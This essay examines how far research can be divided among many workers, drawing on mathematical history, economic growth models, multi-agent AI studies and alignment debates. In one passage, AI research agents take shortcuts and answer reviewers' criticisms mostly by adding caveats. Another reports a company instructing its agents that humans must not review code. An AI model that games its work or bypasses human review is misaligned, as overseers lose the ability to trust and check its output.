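Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended a lecture by the mathematician David Hilbert around 1919, later recalled that Hilbert had guessed how long three famous problems would remain unsolved. Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He thought the youngest people in the hall might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He thought nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

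Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, and Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994. Hilbert died in 1943 with the Riemann hypothesis still open. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that researchers have since verified the proof, but it doesn't name them and still calls the proof "supposed".

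If the proof stands, mathematicians solved the three problems in exactly the reverse of Hilbert's order. This is weak evidence against his judgement, because a random ranking of three problems would be exactly reversed one time in six. His guess about Fermat was fairly good, since an 18-year-old listener would have been 93 when Wiles finished the proof.

Hilbert was judging difficulty, which is related to serial depth but not the same. A problem is difficult if few people can find the next step, even if only one step remains. The problem of 2^√2 needed a new idea but not a long chain of steps. Aleksandr Gelfond found a method in 1929 that settled the similar case of e^π, and Kuzmin adapted it to 2^√2 within about a year. More mathematicians working on the problem in 1919 might have found the idea sooner, but they would have helped less with a problem that first needed decades of new theory.

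### The route to Fermat's last theorem

The proof of Fermat's last theorem uses elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = a cubic in x. Some elliptic curves are modular, meaning that their numbers of solutions in the arithmetic of remainders match the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called a modular form.

| Year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1955 | Yutaka Taniyama suggests a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, which Goro Shimura later turns into the conjecture that every such curve is modular |
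| 1984 | Gerhard Frey argues that a solution of Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve too strange to be modular |
| 1985 | Jean-Pierre Serre works out exactly what is missing from Frey's argument |
| 1986 | Kenneth Ribet proves the missing part |
| 1993 | Wiles announces a proof that a large class of elliptic curves, including Frey's, is modular, but a referee finds a gap |
| 1994 | Wiles repairs the gap with help from Richard Taylor |

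If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p of 5 or more, that solution would define Frey's curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Ribet showed that this curve could not be modular, and Wiles showed that it would have to be, so no such solution exists. Mathematicians had ruled out solutions for the smaller exponents long before.

Nobody could have listed these steps in 1975. The conjecture about elliptic curves was twenty years old, but mathematicians did not know that it would settle Fermat's problem. The established method, which Ernst Kummer had developed in the nineteenth century, dealt with one exponent at a time. By about 1976, Samuel Wagstaff had used a computer to cover every exponent up to 125,000. Each exponent can go to a different machine, but no number of machines could check infinitely many exponents. Someone who judged the problem by its established method would have thought it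 parallelisable and missed the sequence of steps that led to the proof.

Wiles also relied on a theory that Barry Mazur developed only in the late 1980s. Even after 1986, when the theorem depended on just one unproved conjecture, Wiles could not have listed the remaining steps. The method he used in 1993 failed at a crucial point, and he succeeded by returning to an approach he had given up.

Ribet's theorem and Wiles's theorem do not depend on each other, so two teams could in principle have proved them at the same time. Wiles began after Ribet had finished because he did not know until then that proving the conjecture would also prove Fermat's last theorem. He then worked for seven years almost entirely in secret, so we can't tell whether colleagues would have shortened the work.

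### Proofs by many hands

A finite simple group is a finite set of symmetries that cannot be broken down into simpler ones, much as a prime number cannot be factored. In lectures in Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step programme for finding all of them. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills more than 10,000 journal pages.

The logic of the proof made it easier to divide. Mathematicians assumed that some simple group was missing from their list and studied the smallest such group. Every simple group smaller than that one had to be on the list, so people working on one case could often use the list for smaller groups without waiting for the other cases to be finished. Gorenstein could plan the work because much of the theory already existed. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson had published a 255-page proof that settled the case of groups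 with an odd number of elements, and others had built on their methods. Most of these tools did not exist in 1950, so a plan made then could not have included them.

Checking the proof was harder to organise than dividing up the work. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the case of the "quasithin" groups rested on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that case, more than 1,200 pages long, in 2004, 21 years after the announcement.

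In 2009 Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many mathematicians could solve a problem together by posting partial ideas in public. In the first Polymath project, which tested this, 27 people wrote about 800 comments in 37 days and found a new proof of a theorem about patterns in high-dimensional grids.

A later Polymath project worked on the gaps between primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million. His argument uses a list of shifts, such as 0, 2 and 6. If at least two of the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6 are prime for infinitely many values of n, then infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 6 apart. Nobody can prove that condition for such a short list, but Zhang proved the equivalent for a list of 3.5 million shifts. The bound on the gap is the difference between the largest and smallest shifts.

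| Result | Shifts needed | Bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, spring 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath, summer 2013 | 632 | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, November 2013 | 105 | 600 |
| Polymath, April 2014 | 50 | 246 |

Participants could work on separate parts of the argument. Some improved the estimates of how evenly primes are spread, others reduced the number of shifts a given estimate required, and others searched by computer for narrower lists. An improvement in any part lowered the bound, so everyone could see at once whether a contribution had helped.

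Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher, found a different method that needed only an estimate from the 1960s instead of Zhang's new one. Terence Tao independently found a similar method at about the same time. Because the final bound of 246 builds on Maynard's method, much of the group's rapid work from the summer of 2013 was not needed for it.

In 2010, participants in another Polymath project worked on a problem of Paul Erdős about sequences of plus and minus ones. They reduced it to a simpler form but could not solve it. Tao solved it in 2015 using that reduction and a new theorem by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. The participants in 2010 had no way to know that the solution would depend on this theorem, and more comments on the blog would probably not have produced it.

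### Fixed statements and cheap checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Before they translate a long proof into Lean, they usually write a blueprint, which breaks the proof into small statements and records which depend on which. In 2023 volunteers used a blueprint to formalise a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, in about three weeks. Tao posted lists of outstanding tasks, and contributors claimed them first come, first served.

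A blueprint shows that people can work on the steps of a proof at the same time, even when each step depends logically on the one before. Suppose a theorem follows from statement B, and B follows from statement A. Once somebody has written down A and B exactly, one person can prove A while a second derives B from A and a third derives the theorem from B. If the second person fails, however, B may need rewording and the third person's work may be wasted.

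Mathematicians can divide the work of proving a theorem only if somebody knows the intermediate statements. Fermat's last theorem was stated in the seventeenth century, but until the 1980s nobody could have listed the intermediate statements needed to prove it. Formalising a known proof is much easier to divide because its author has already found the steps.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to divide up mathematical work before anyone knew the proofs. The project studied laws that may hold for an operation combining two elements of a set into one, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Its participants took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each pair, whether every operation that obeys one also obeys the other. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Averaging two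 numbers is commutative, but averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

There were 22,028,942 such questions. The project began in September 2024, and more than fifty contributors had answered all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37 percent of the implications were true, and 10,657 of those needed a direct proof. The rest followed by combining others, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Contributors reserved tasks online, software prevented two people from reserving the same one, and Lean checked the proofs. Bolan and colleagues contrast this with Polymath, where human moderators had to review and combine contributions, which would have been impossible for millions of statements.

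The contributors could not write a full blueprint in advance. They mostly made progress when somebody found a technique that settled many questions at once, often with the help of automated provers. About two dozen of the false implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. A few questions therefore took up a large part of the project's seven months, although the other 22 million could be divided among contributors. Nobody could settle one related question, about finite sets.

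The organisers chose the problem because they predicted that the work could be divided, and they were right. But because they selected the problem this way, their success is only weak evidence of how well mathematicians can judge whether problems they did not select can be divided.

Strangers could work separately on this project without having to trust each other, because the statements were fixed and the proofs were easy to check. The classification of simple groups also had fixed statements, but only a few specialists could check the proofs, and the error about the quasithin groups lasted for decades. Lean makes checking much easier, though somebody must still make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

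### Einstein and Grothendieck

Several people contributed to general relativity, although it can look like eight years of solitary thought by Einstein. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and in November 1915 he published the equations that relate gravity to the curvature of space and time. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry in 1908, and earlier mathematicians had developed the theory of curved spaces. Marcel Grossmann introduced Einstein to that theory in 1912 and wrote a paper with him the following year. Michele Besso worked with Einstein on the orbit of Mercury, and Tullio Levi-Civita criticised his derivations by letter in 1915.

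The eight years probably also overstate how much of the work had to be done in sequence. In his notebook from the winter of 1912–13, Einstein wrote down equations close to the final ones but rejected them for mistaken reasons. He then spent more than two years on incorrect equations. If a colleague had found the mistake in 1913, Einstein might have saved much of that time.

In the summer of 1915 Einstein lectured in Göttingen on his unfinished theory of general relativity, and Hilbert heard him. By November Hilbert was close to the same equations as Einstein, although historians disagree about how much he had worked out before he saw Einstein's. Once Einstein had worked out what kind of equation to look for, a second person could make progress within months. After publication, Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution within weeks, and British astronomers tested the bending of starlight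 during the eclipse of 1919.

Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, in the late 1950s and 1960s. He drew on the work of Serre, with whom he corresponded for years. Jean Dieudonné helped him write the foundations, which run to well over a thousand pages, and members of his seminar near Paris developed and wrote up much of the rest. One of his aims was to prove the conjectures André Weil published in 1949 about counting the solutions of equations in the arithmetic of remainders. Michael Artin and Jean-Louis Verdier helped him build the main tool for this, étale cohomology.

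Grothendieck misjudged the order of the remaining steps. He expected the last and hardest of Weil's conjectures to follow from more general statements he called the standard conjectures. His former student Pierre Deligne proved it in 1973 without them, partly by adapting an idea from the theory of modular forms. Deligne did need étale cohomology, so that step had to come first. But Grothendieck knew the framework better than anyone, and a planner who relied on him would have treated the standard conjectures as a required step too.

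Einstein and Grothendieck each supplied a framework that many other people carried out. Building the framework looks more serial than carrying it out, since each man spent years revising ideas that others did not yet share. These histories don't show whether two people could have built either framework faster, because nobody tried. The two cases are also a biased sample, since people choose them as examples of work that seems to have been done alone.

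### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 groups, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

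Checking has been slow. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction in the other two. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Lean has checked the main result in 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 out of 372 problems, probably because one problem can have several manuscripts. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of formalised results at about 42 percent. It also quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right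 or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even the formalised results need human checking. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution.

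The number of manuscripts is no evidence about serial depth, because anyone with enough computers can work on 4,000 separate problems at once. How the model solved each problem is more relevant. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues consider too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents. Sutherland considers the single-agent claim unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

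If the claim is true, many problems that had been open for decades needed neither a large team nor much more work, so their age was a poor guide to how many steps remained. But the model started from the mathematics of 2026. A problem can need little more work today because other people spent fifty years developing the tools, as they did for Fermat's last theorem. Computing time, like person-years, also measures total work and not how many of the steps had to happen in order.

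Two of the most ambitious results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, and the other concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. Alex Kontorovich explains, in a comment reproduced in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), that mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that grows ever thinner, while the manuscript claims to exclude them from a strip of fixed width. These results may have needed longer chains of steps or more attempts.

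Nobody is known to have predicted which of the 4,000 problems the model would solve, so the release does not test foresight. OpenAI could allow such a test by publishing all the problems without the outcomes. Mathematicians who had not seen the manuscripts could then estimate how many dependent steps each problem still needed, and compare their estimates with the model's successes and failures. So far OpenAI has not released the list of failures.

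Mathematicians may also take much longer to understand the results than the model took to produce them. Many of the manuscripts run to more than 100 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field and found that only seven were relevant and one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians can divide the manuscripts among themselves, but a long argument is hard to split up when each reader needs to follow all of it.

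AI may speed up this work too. In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit reports that a group of physicists released the Lean code of a later OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, and that within hours other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of it. He also argues that OpenAI had greatly overstated the result. Mathematicians don't always have to understand a proof before they use it, either. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's Hodge result had simplified his research, although nobody had yet checked the proof and he wasn't sure that anyone understood it.

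## What extra researchers and extra AI agents add

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, so knowing how much each extra researcher adds has become more important. Economists have long used a single number to describe this for a whole field. More recently, computer scientists have tested teams of AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps), and companies have seen what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job.

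### One number for a whole field

If two laboratories unknowingly run the same experiment, the second result adds little. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones allowed for such duplication in a model of growth:

new knowledge per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the amount of research effort, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, discounts duplicated effort. The table shows how many times faster research goes when a field hires more people and nothing else changes.

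| Researchers multiplied by | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A field that doubled its staff would therefore do ten years' work in five years if λ is 1, about six if λ is 0.75, and about seven if λ is 0.5.

Long-run records of growth are not enough to find λ. If knowledge has grown at a steady percentage rate, R^λ × A^(φ−1) must have stayed constant, which means that:

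growth rate of knowledge / growth rate of research effort = λ/(1 − φ)

Suppose knowledge grew by 3 percent a year while research effort grew by 2 percent. The ratio is 1.5, which is consistent with both λ = 1, φ = 1/3 and λ = 0.5, φ = 2/3. But a field that suddenly doubled its staff would progress twice as fast if λ is 1 and only 41 percent faster if λ is 0.5. Economists therefore have to assume a value for λ, or look for cases in which research effort changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

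Researchers could not identify a particular bottleneck from λ, even if they knew its value accurately. Suppose doubling the staff makes half of a field's projects go twice as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. On average, projects go 1.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6, although no single project speeds up by that amount.

The effect of one doubling is also a poor guide to the effect of the next. By Amdahl's law, a job with a serial share of 41 percent goes 1.41 times as fast when a second worker joins, the same as if λ were 0.5. With a hundred workers, λ = 0.5 would give a tenfold speed-up, but the job with the 41 percent serial share can never go more than about 2.4 times as fast. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, uses a model that treats bottlenecks separately, and he proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field.

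### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell objects that the standard models put no upper limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. Even with λ at 0.5, they imply that the robot factory in his example could make a year's improvements in ten minutes if it hired about 2.8 billion times as many engineers.

This matters for forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and progress keeps accelerating. In the usual model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Research effort then grows in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, and progress accelerates if λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1. That ratio equals the past growth of algorithm quality divided by the past growth of research effort, so forecasters can apparently estimate it from historical data. Forethought's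 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites empirical evidence that such feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

Trammell's ceiling is the amount of research effort that parallelisation technology allows a field to use at once. The outcome depends on how fast this ceiling rises after AI takes over the research:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusion still holds.
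- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

The historical ratio is still informative. If algorithm quality has grown more slowly than research effort, Trammell's model predicts no explosion from better algorithms alone. If quality has grown faster, forecasters also need to know how quickly parallelisation technology improves.

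A limit on how many researchers a field can use may not show up in past data. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and their number grows tenfold each year, while its tools can coordinate 1,000 people at first and that number doubles each year. After one year the field has 1,000 researchers and could use 2,000, so the data up to then would show no sign of a limit. After three years it has 100,000 researchers but can use only 8,000.

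Trammell names the serial depth of experiments and the difficulty of coordinating researchers as two bottlenecks in AI research. He argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store large enough to hold them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and earlier results help them choose.

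Coordination may be easier to improve, because AI researchers can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents work on one project, as an example of parallelisation technology. But raising the number of agents that can usefully work together is itself a research problem with the same limits. Automation could also speed up research without using more researchers at once, for example if each AI system became better at judging which ideas to pursue.

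Trammell proposes measuring how many agents can usefully work on a problem at once by giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

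The experiment would have to separate the diminishing returns to working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem as the easy improvements run out. One way might be to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. If ten agents need eight days to reach a certain training speed and a hundred need four, then ten times as many agents only halved the time needed to solve the same problem.

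Trammell's technical paper also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements each help by the same amount with or without the other, people could have discovered them at the same time. If one helps only after the other is in place, people probably had to discover them in sequence. These comparisons would measure serial depth after the fact. Forecasters could then test whether experts who had not seen the history could predict the serial depth.

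### Teams of agents on divisible and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The teams, usually of three agents, worked in one of four ways:

- Independent agents worked alone, and the system simply put their answers together.
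- In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it.
- In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let agents talk to each other directly.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how the best and worst kinds of team compared.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
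| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% higher | 57% higher |
| Web research | 32% | 9% higher | 35% lower |
| Office work | 63% | 6% higher | 11% lower |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 2% higher | 19% lower |
| Fixing software | 52% | 2% lower | 15% lower |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 39% lower | 70% lower |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the planning tasks, set in the video game Minecraft, agents had to make objects through steps that depended on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, which took no time, and another check an inventory that every agent could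 already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

These losses don't show that extra agents slow down sequential work. The total budget was fixed, so each agent in a team got only part of it, and messages between agents used up some of that. Debating teams took 26 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent. Hiring more researchers normally increases the total effort, and a manager wants to know whether the work will finish sooner. The experiment measured success rates, not finishing times. If every agent on a Minecraft team had a full budget, one of them could do the whole task while the others did nothing. The team would then do only as well as a single agent, as one would expect of serial work.

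Kim and colleagues also tested teams of up to nine agents, using two Google models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger model did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in web development. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. A larger team might still finish earlier, even if each agent processes more text. Trammell has in mind an experiment that would measure how much research progress extra agents add, and neither study does this.

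### Choosing the arrangement in advance

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a formula could predict the best arrangement. Its inputs included the model's general ability, the number of agents, the number of tools a task involved, a single agent's success rate and measures of how each kind of team communicated. They fitted the formula to some of the 260 combinations and tested it on the rest. It picked the best arrangement 87 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a formula that used only the model's ability and 20 percent for a random choice.

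This test was easier than the problem a research planner faces, because the combinations held back came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the formula. For example, the team fitted the formula to other models' results on financial questions before using it to choose an arrangement for a financial question. When the team left out an entire set of tasks, the formula predicted success rates poorly.

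The formula also selected the wrong type of team when Kim and colleagues tested it on web research with three models not used to fit it (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash). It selected hybrid teams for all three and predicted a success rate of 56 percent. Hybrid teams succeeded 39 to 44 percent of the time, and every model did better with a centralised or decentralised team. Some broader patterns still held, including that teams help less when a single agent already does well.

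None of the formula's inputs directly measures whether the steps of a task depend on each other. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a separate complexity score that takes this dependence into account, and they concluded that teams help below a score of about 0.40 and hurt above it. But they based the score partly on how teams had performed, so it cannot count as a forecast. It also fails to separate the two clearest cases. Teams did much better than single agents on the financial questions, which scored 0.407, and much worse on the Minecraft tasks, which scored 0.419. The explanation that agents can divide up the work in the financial questions but not in the Minecraft tasks came from reading the agents' logs after the runs.

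The finding that held up best under statistical checks was that teams help little once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This rule correctly predicts the results for both finance, where single agents succeeded 35 percent of the time, and Minecraft, where they succeeded 57 percent, without using any information about sequence. It doesn't explain why teams did so much worse in Minecraft than on the office tasks, where single agents did even better. Sequence is a plausible reason, but six sets of tasks are too few to separate its effect from those of other differences between the tasks.

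The rule may still be useful in practice, because a manager can try a single agent before paying for a team. A harder test of foresight would be to have people sort new sets of tasks into divisible and sequential ones before any agent has tried them.

### When writing code speeds up and reviewing doesn't

Programmers submit changes to a product as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

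The cautious estimate from He and colleagues is that using AI made a developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, although developers chose when to start using it and how much. Output rose by 44 percent in code collections begun since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not explain the larger rise.

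The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which people left written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, but the rate of undone changes is a rough measure that can miss defects.

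The company had too few reviewers, which is different from a serial bottleneck. Each change has to wait for its own review, but two people can review two changes at the same time. Someone who concluded from the backlog that the work was serial would have been wrong, since more reviewers or automated review could clear the backlog.

This shortage was also easy to foresee. If engineers write 100 changes a month and reviewers can handle 130, review will fall behind well before output doubles. He and colleagues say one would expect this bottleneck when AI speeds up writing and human review capacity stays the same, but they wrote this after seeing the data. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so by that measure it was succeeding while reviewers were falling behind. He and colleagues advise other companies to plan for review capacity and decide in advance which changes may skip human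 review.

Many programmers noticed the problem once it had arrived. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes blog posts by people who already had the problem, with titles such as "AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same imbalance at many organisations, and disagreement about how to respond. Some developers see human review as the obstacle, and the company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. Others want people to remain accountable at every step. Companies that drop human review are in effect predicting that they won't lose the time they save to later repairs, and they could record that prediction now and check it.

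Another bottleneck may come after review. He and his colleagues could not measure how much the extra code accomplished, and customers benefit only if the code leads to a better product.

### Agents with an open research question

Programming is only part of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and additional funds for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

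The agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with people helping mainly with logistics and one software bug. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders may have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the same questions. But Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same weaknesses when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

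A larger budget would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small experiments. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

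More agents might have helped if each had properly tested a different idea. But ten copies of an agent that gives up too early might produce ten weak papers. Kirgis and colleagues did not vary the number of agents, so their experiment can't show whether more would have helped.

Agents have done better on problems where they can use a score to measure their progress. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including an automated search by a team at Prime Intellect that reportedly beat the best human results at training NanoGPT quickly. Trammell's proposed experiment uses the same kind of problem, so it could overstate how much extra agents would add to research without a reliable score.

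Kirgis and colleagues also collected forecasts from twelve collaborators, who knew how the experiment would work but not which research questions the agents would get. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most of those who expected failure blamed a lack of creativity and judgement, as the graders later did, and ten of the twelve correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which did not happen. A laboratory that relied on that forecast would have assigned programmers to help the agents fix errors, but the agents needed someone to tell them that their approach had failed and they should start again.

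## Forecasts about which AI alignment work is serial

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. It ranges from experiments on existing language models to mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason. People in the field have argued for more than a decade about which parts of it are serial. They made many of these judgements years before anyone could check them, but rarely said what result would prove a judgement wrong.

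### Yudkowsky's odds

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether slower economic growth would be good for AI safety. He expected safe AI to require mathematical insights that build on one another, and unsafe AI to be easier to assemble from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. He therefore thought that extra researchers would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, and that slower growth would leave more years for safety work. He thought two problems in particular had to be worked on step by step: designing an AI that stays stable while it improves itself, and giving it the right goals.

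Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that this argument relied on a long list of claims. He would give none of them more than even odds, and he put the chance that all of them were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied by giving odds of 2:1 to 4:1 (67 to 80 percent) to the claim that safe AI has more problems that depend heavily on insight and are hard to divide. He called this claim the main weak point of his argument, but thought the case that safe AI would be easier to divide was even weaker.

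These odds compare two kinds of work without estimating how much sequential work either needs. Yudkowsky could be right even if safe AI needed only five years of sequential work, as long as unsafe AI needed less. AI companies have since relied heavily on computing power, as he expected of unsafe AI, but nobody has finished a theory of safe AI whose steps we could count. Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence about his judgement, because someone who gives odds of 3:1 expects to be wrong a quarter of the time.

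Christiano also doubted that more people would make things worse even if safety did depend on theory. He compared AI to a dam that engineers must understand before they build it, and said it would be odd to argue that hiring more engineers makes the dam less safe because one of them might stumble on a way to build it without understanding it. Another commenter pointed out that the chip industry had already spent so much on research that it had probably used up most of the gains from adding people, while safety research had used up few of them. A field can therefore benefit from early recruits even if much of its work must be done in sequence.

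Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth would have the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do a sequence of work that would have taken several. For example, a theory that takes 60 years of thought at today's pace needs two people with 30-year careers, working one after the other, and the second must first learn what the first knew. If better tools double the pace, one person can finish it.

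Grace assumed that economic growth would not obviously change the number of AI researchers, but Yudkowsky expected a richer world to have more of them. If growth makes everyone twice as fast, dangerous AI and the safety work both take half the time. If growth instead doubles the number of researchers, dangerous AI may still arrive sooner, but safety work that must be done in sequence takes as long as before. Grace noted that her argument would fail if growth sped up some things but not people's ability to think and prepare.

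### Soares's rule of thumb

In 2022 Soares, who then led MIRI, gave a rule for sorting alignment work. Work is easier to divide the closer it is to observing the behaviour of existing systems, and more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. His clearest example of parallelisable work was a large number of people studying how an AI thinks, if they had good tools for looking inside it, and his clearest example of serial work was developing a theory of minds or of optimisation. He placed much current research somewhere in between. Because he and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute, their agreement is not independent evidence.

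Soares suggested that concepts might take so long because, in the worst case, a field needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory. They know the theory well enough to see where it is still confused, and are young enough to look at the problem in a new way. He saw this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. He also used a toy model in which parts of the alignment problem take 25 years each. Copies of one AI model might not shorten the wait by much, because they would tend to see the problem in the same way.

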